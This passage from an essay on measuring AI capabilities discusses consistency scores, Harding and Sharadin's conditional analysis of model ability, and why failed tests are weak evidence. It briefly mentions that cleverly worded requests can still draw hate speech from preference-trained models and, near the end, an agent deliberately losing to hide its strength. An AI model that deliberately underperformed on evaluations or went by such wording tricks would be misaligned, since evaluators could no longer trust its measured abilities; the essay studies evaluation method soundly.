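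The consistency score C doesn't measure ability, since a model that fails every time gets a perfect score. Estimating C from five attempts also makes a model look more consistent than it is. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, all five have the same outcome in about one of every 16 tasks, and C averages 0.2 instead of 0. The low consistency reported is therefore, if anything, an overestimate.

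Repeating the same tasks gives little evidence about performance on new ones. A model that passed all 130 attempts on τ-bench would have passed only 26 different tasks, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for new tasks of the same kind would be about 0.11. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one set-up for each set of tasks, and acknowledge that other set-ups could give different results.

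### What counts as trying

The success rates above include attempts in which a model may have been doing something other than the task. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) adapt the conditional analysis of ability to deal with this. They focus on large language models, which are AI systems that generate text.

They compare a model with Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin may fail because the light is poor, although he has the ability. He may also succeed without it. Perhaps he has seen all these vases before with their labels, or perhaps he is picking out the damaged ones and the forgeries happen to be damaged. On their account, a model M is able to do φ if and only if

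there is some set of background conditions in which the following reliably holds: if the best explanation of M's output is that it was directed at doing φ, then M succeeds at φ.

The background conditions include how we word the question and how the software chooses words from the model's probabilities. Harding and Sharadin call the "if" part trying, but it doesn't require a will or an intention. They suggest a behavioural test, in which an output counts as an attempt at φ if it changes when we change the question in ways that matter for φ, but not when we change it in other ways.

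Suppose we ask a model for 23 + 34 and it answers 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24 and stay the same when we write "plus" instead of "+". If we told it to answer 57 to every question, its answer won't change when we replace 23 with 24. If we told it to pick a random number between 50 and 60, its answer may change when we write "plus". A correct answer isn't evidence that the model can add in either of these cases.

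Real tests have gone wrong in this way. Harding and Sharadin cite a study of the language model BERT, which did well at judging whether a conclusion follows from premises. Much of its success came from simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples designed to make those rules fail. Another study found that GPT-4 had memorised most of a set of questions about cause and effect.

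To evaluate a model, we ask it many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that weren't attempts, and look for a set of conditions in which the remaining attempts reliably succeed. This method also distinguishes two ways of improving a score. Harding and Sharadin think that showing a model solved examples makes it more likely to try the right task, whereas asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it tries.

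### Objections to the account

Discarding outputs can make an agent look better than it is. Suppose a child adds two-digit numbers but always forgets to carry from the units column, so that 27 + 15 comes out as 32. The units need no carrying in 55 of the 100 pairs of digits, so if all pairs are equally common, she is right 55% of the time. Her answers are better predicted by supposing that she is succeeding at "adding without carrying" than that she is trying to add and failing. If we discard her wrong answers on the grounds that she wasn't trying to add, her success rate rises from 0.55 to 1, and we conclude that she can add. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on the method when the model tries on only a narrow range of questions. Their warning helps here only if we notice that every discarded sum involved carrying. As with cheating, we should report how many outputs we discarded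 and how the result changes if we count them as failures.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the behavioural test also has limits. When the task is translation, almost any change to the sentence matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. It is unclear how much we must reword a question to be sure that the model hasn't memorised the answer. Behaviour also can't separate two abilities that would always produce the same outputs, and "real" understanding of language and mere sensitivity to word patterns might be two such abilities. For such cases they suggest examining the model's internal workings.

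Training raises a harder problem. Developers often train a model on people's preferences between its outputs, so that it stops producing things like hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that the model keeps the ability and only becomes less likely to try, since a cleverly worded request can still produce hate speech. But if the training worked so perfectly that no wording ever led the model to try, we would want to say that it had lost the ability. Yet "if it tried, it would succeed" may still be true, as in the case of Mari and the red sweets.

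They reply that they could adopt the act conditional analysis, on which an agent has an ability only if some practically available action would lead to success. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to perform it. This gives the right answer about perfect training, but it weakens their distinction between being unable and being unlikely to try. A model with ordinary training is also unlikely to produce hate speech in response to an ordinary request, so the action would be barely available to it. To say that such a model keeps the ability, they have to count an action as available if any permitted wording of the request makes it likely, and then whether the model has the ability depends on which wordings we permit.

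### Why failure is weak evidence

Harding and Sharadin's account of ability requires success in only one set of conditions, so failure in another doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. They conclude that a fair comparison of two models tests each in the conditions that suit it best, even if those conditions differ. Testing both with the same wording could favour the model that happens to respond better to it.

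Searching for the best conditions reintroduces sampling error. Suppose a model succeeds half the time however we word the question, and we try 20 wordings with ten questions each. The chance that at least one wording gets eight or more right is about 0.68. The best observed rate is no longer a safe lower bound on the model's ability, so we should test the best-scoring wording again on new questions.

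Failures can also come from the test itself. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable output, ambiguous wording and errors in reading the model's answer as reasons a single failed question doesn't show a missing capability. It recommends looking for patterns across groups of similar questions. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, the measured accuracy of the same models rose significantly.

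More trials solve only part of the problem. Suppose we think an agent is 50% likely to have an ability. If it has the ability, it succeeds 90% of the time when the test draws out its best effort, and if it doesn't, it always fails. There may also be a 20% chance that something about the test, such as a misleading instruction, prevents even an able agent from ever succeeding.

| Failures in a row | Probability of ability, if the test certainly draws out best effort | Probability of ability, with a 0.2 chance that it doesn't |
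|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 0.17 |

In the last column, the probability never falls below 0.2/1.2, or 1/6, because we would expect a thousand more failures if the test were bad. But a single success would prove the ability.

Changing the test helps more than repeating it. If a second test has its own independent 0.2 chance of being unsuitable, a long run of failures on both tests lowers the probability that the agent has the ability to 0.04/1.04, or about 0.04. But both tests may be unsuitable for the same reason. For example, a chess player who is hiding her strength to get easier opponents will lose on purpose in both.

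For language models, Harding and Sharadin suggest a different check, which is to train the model a little further on the task. If it succeeds after much less training than it originally received, it probably had the ability already. They add that the amount of extra training needed could measure how hard the ability is to draw out.
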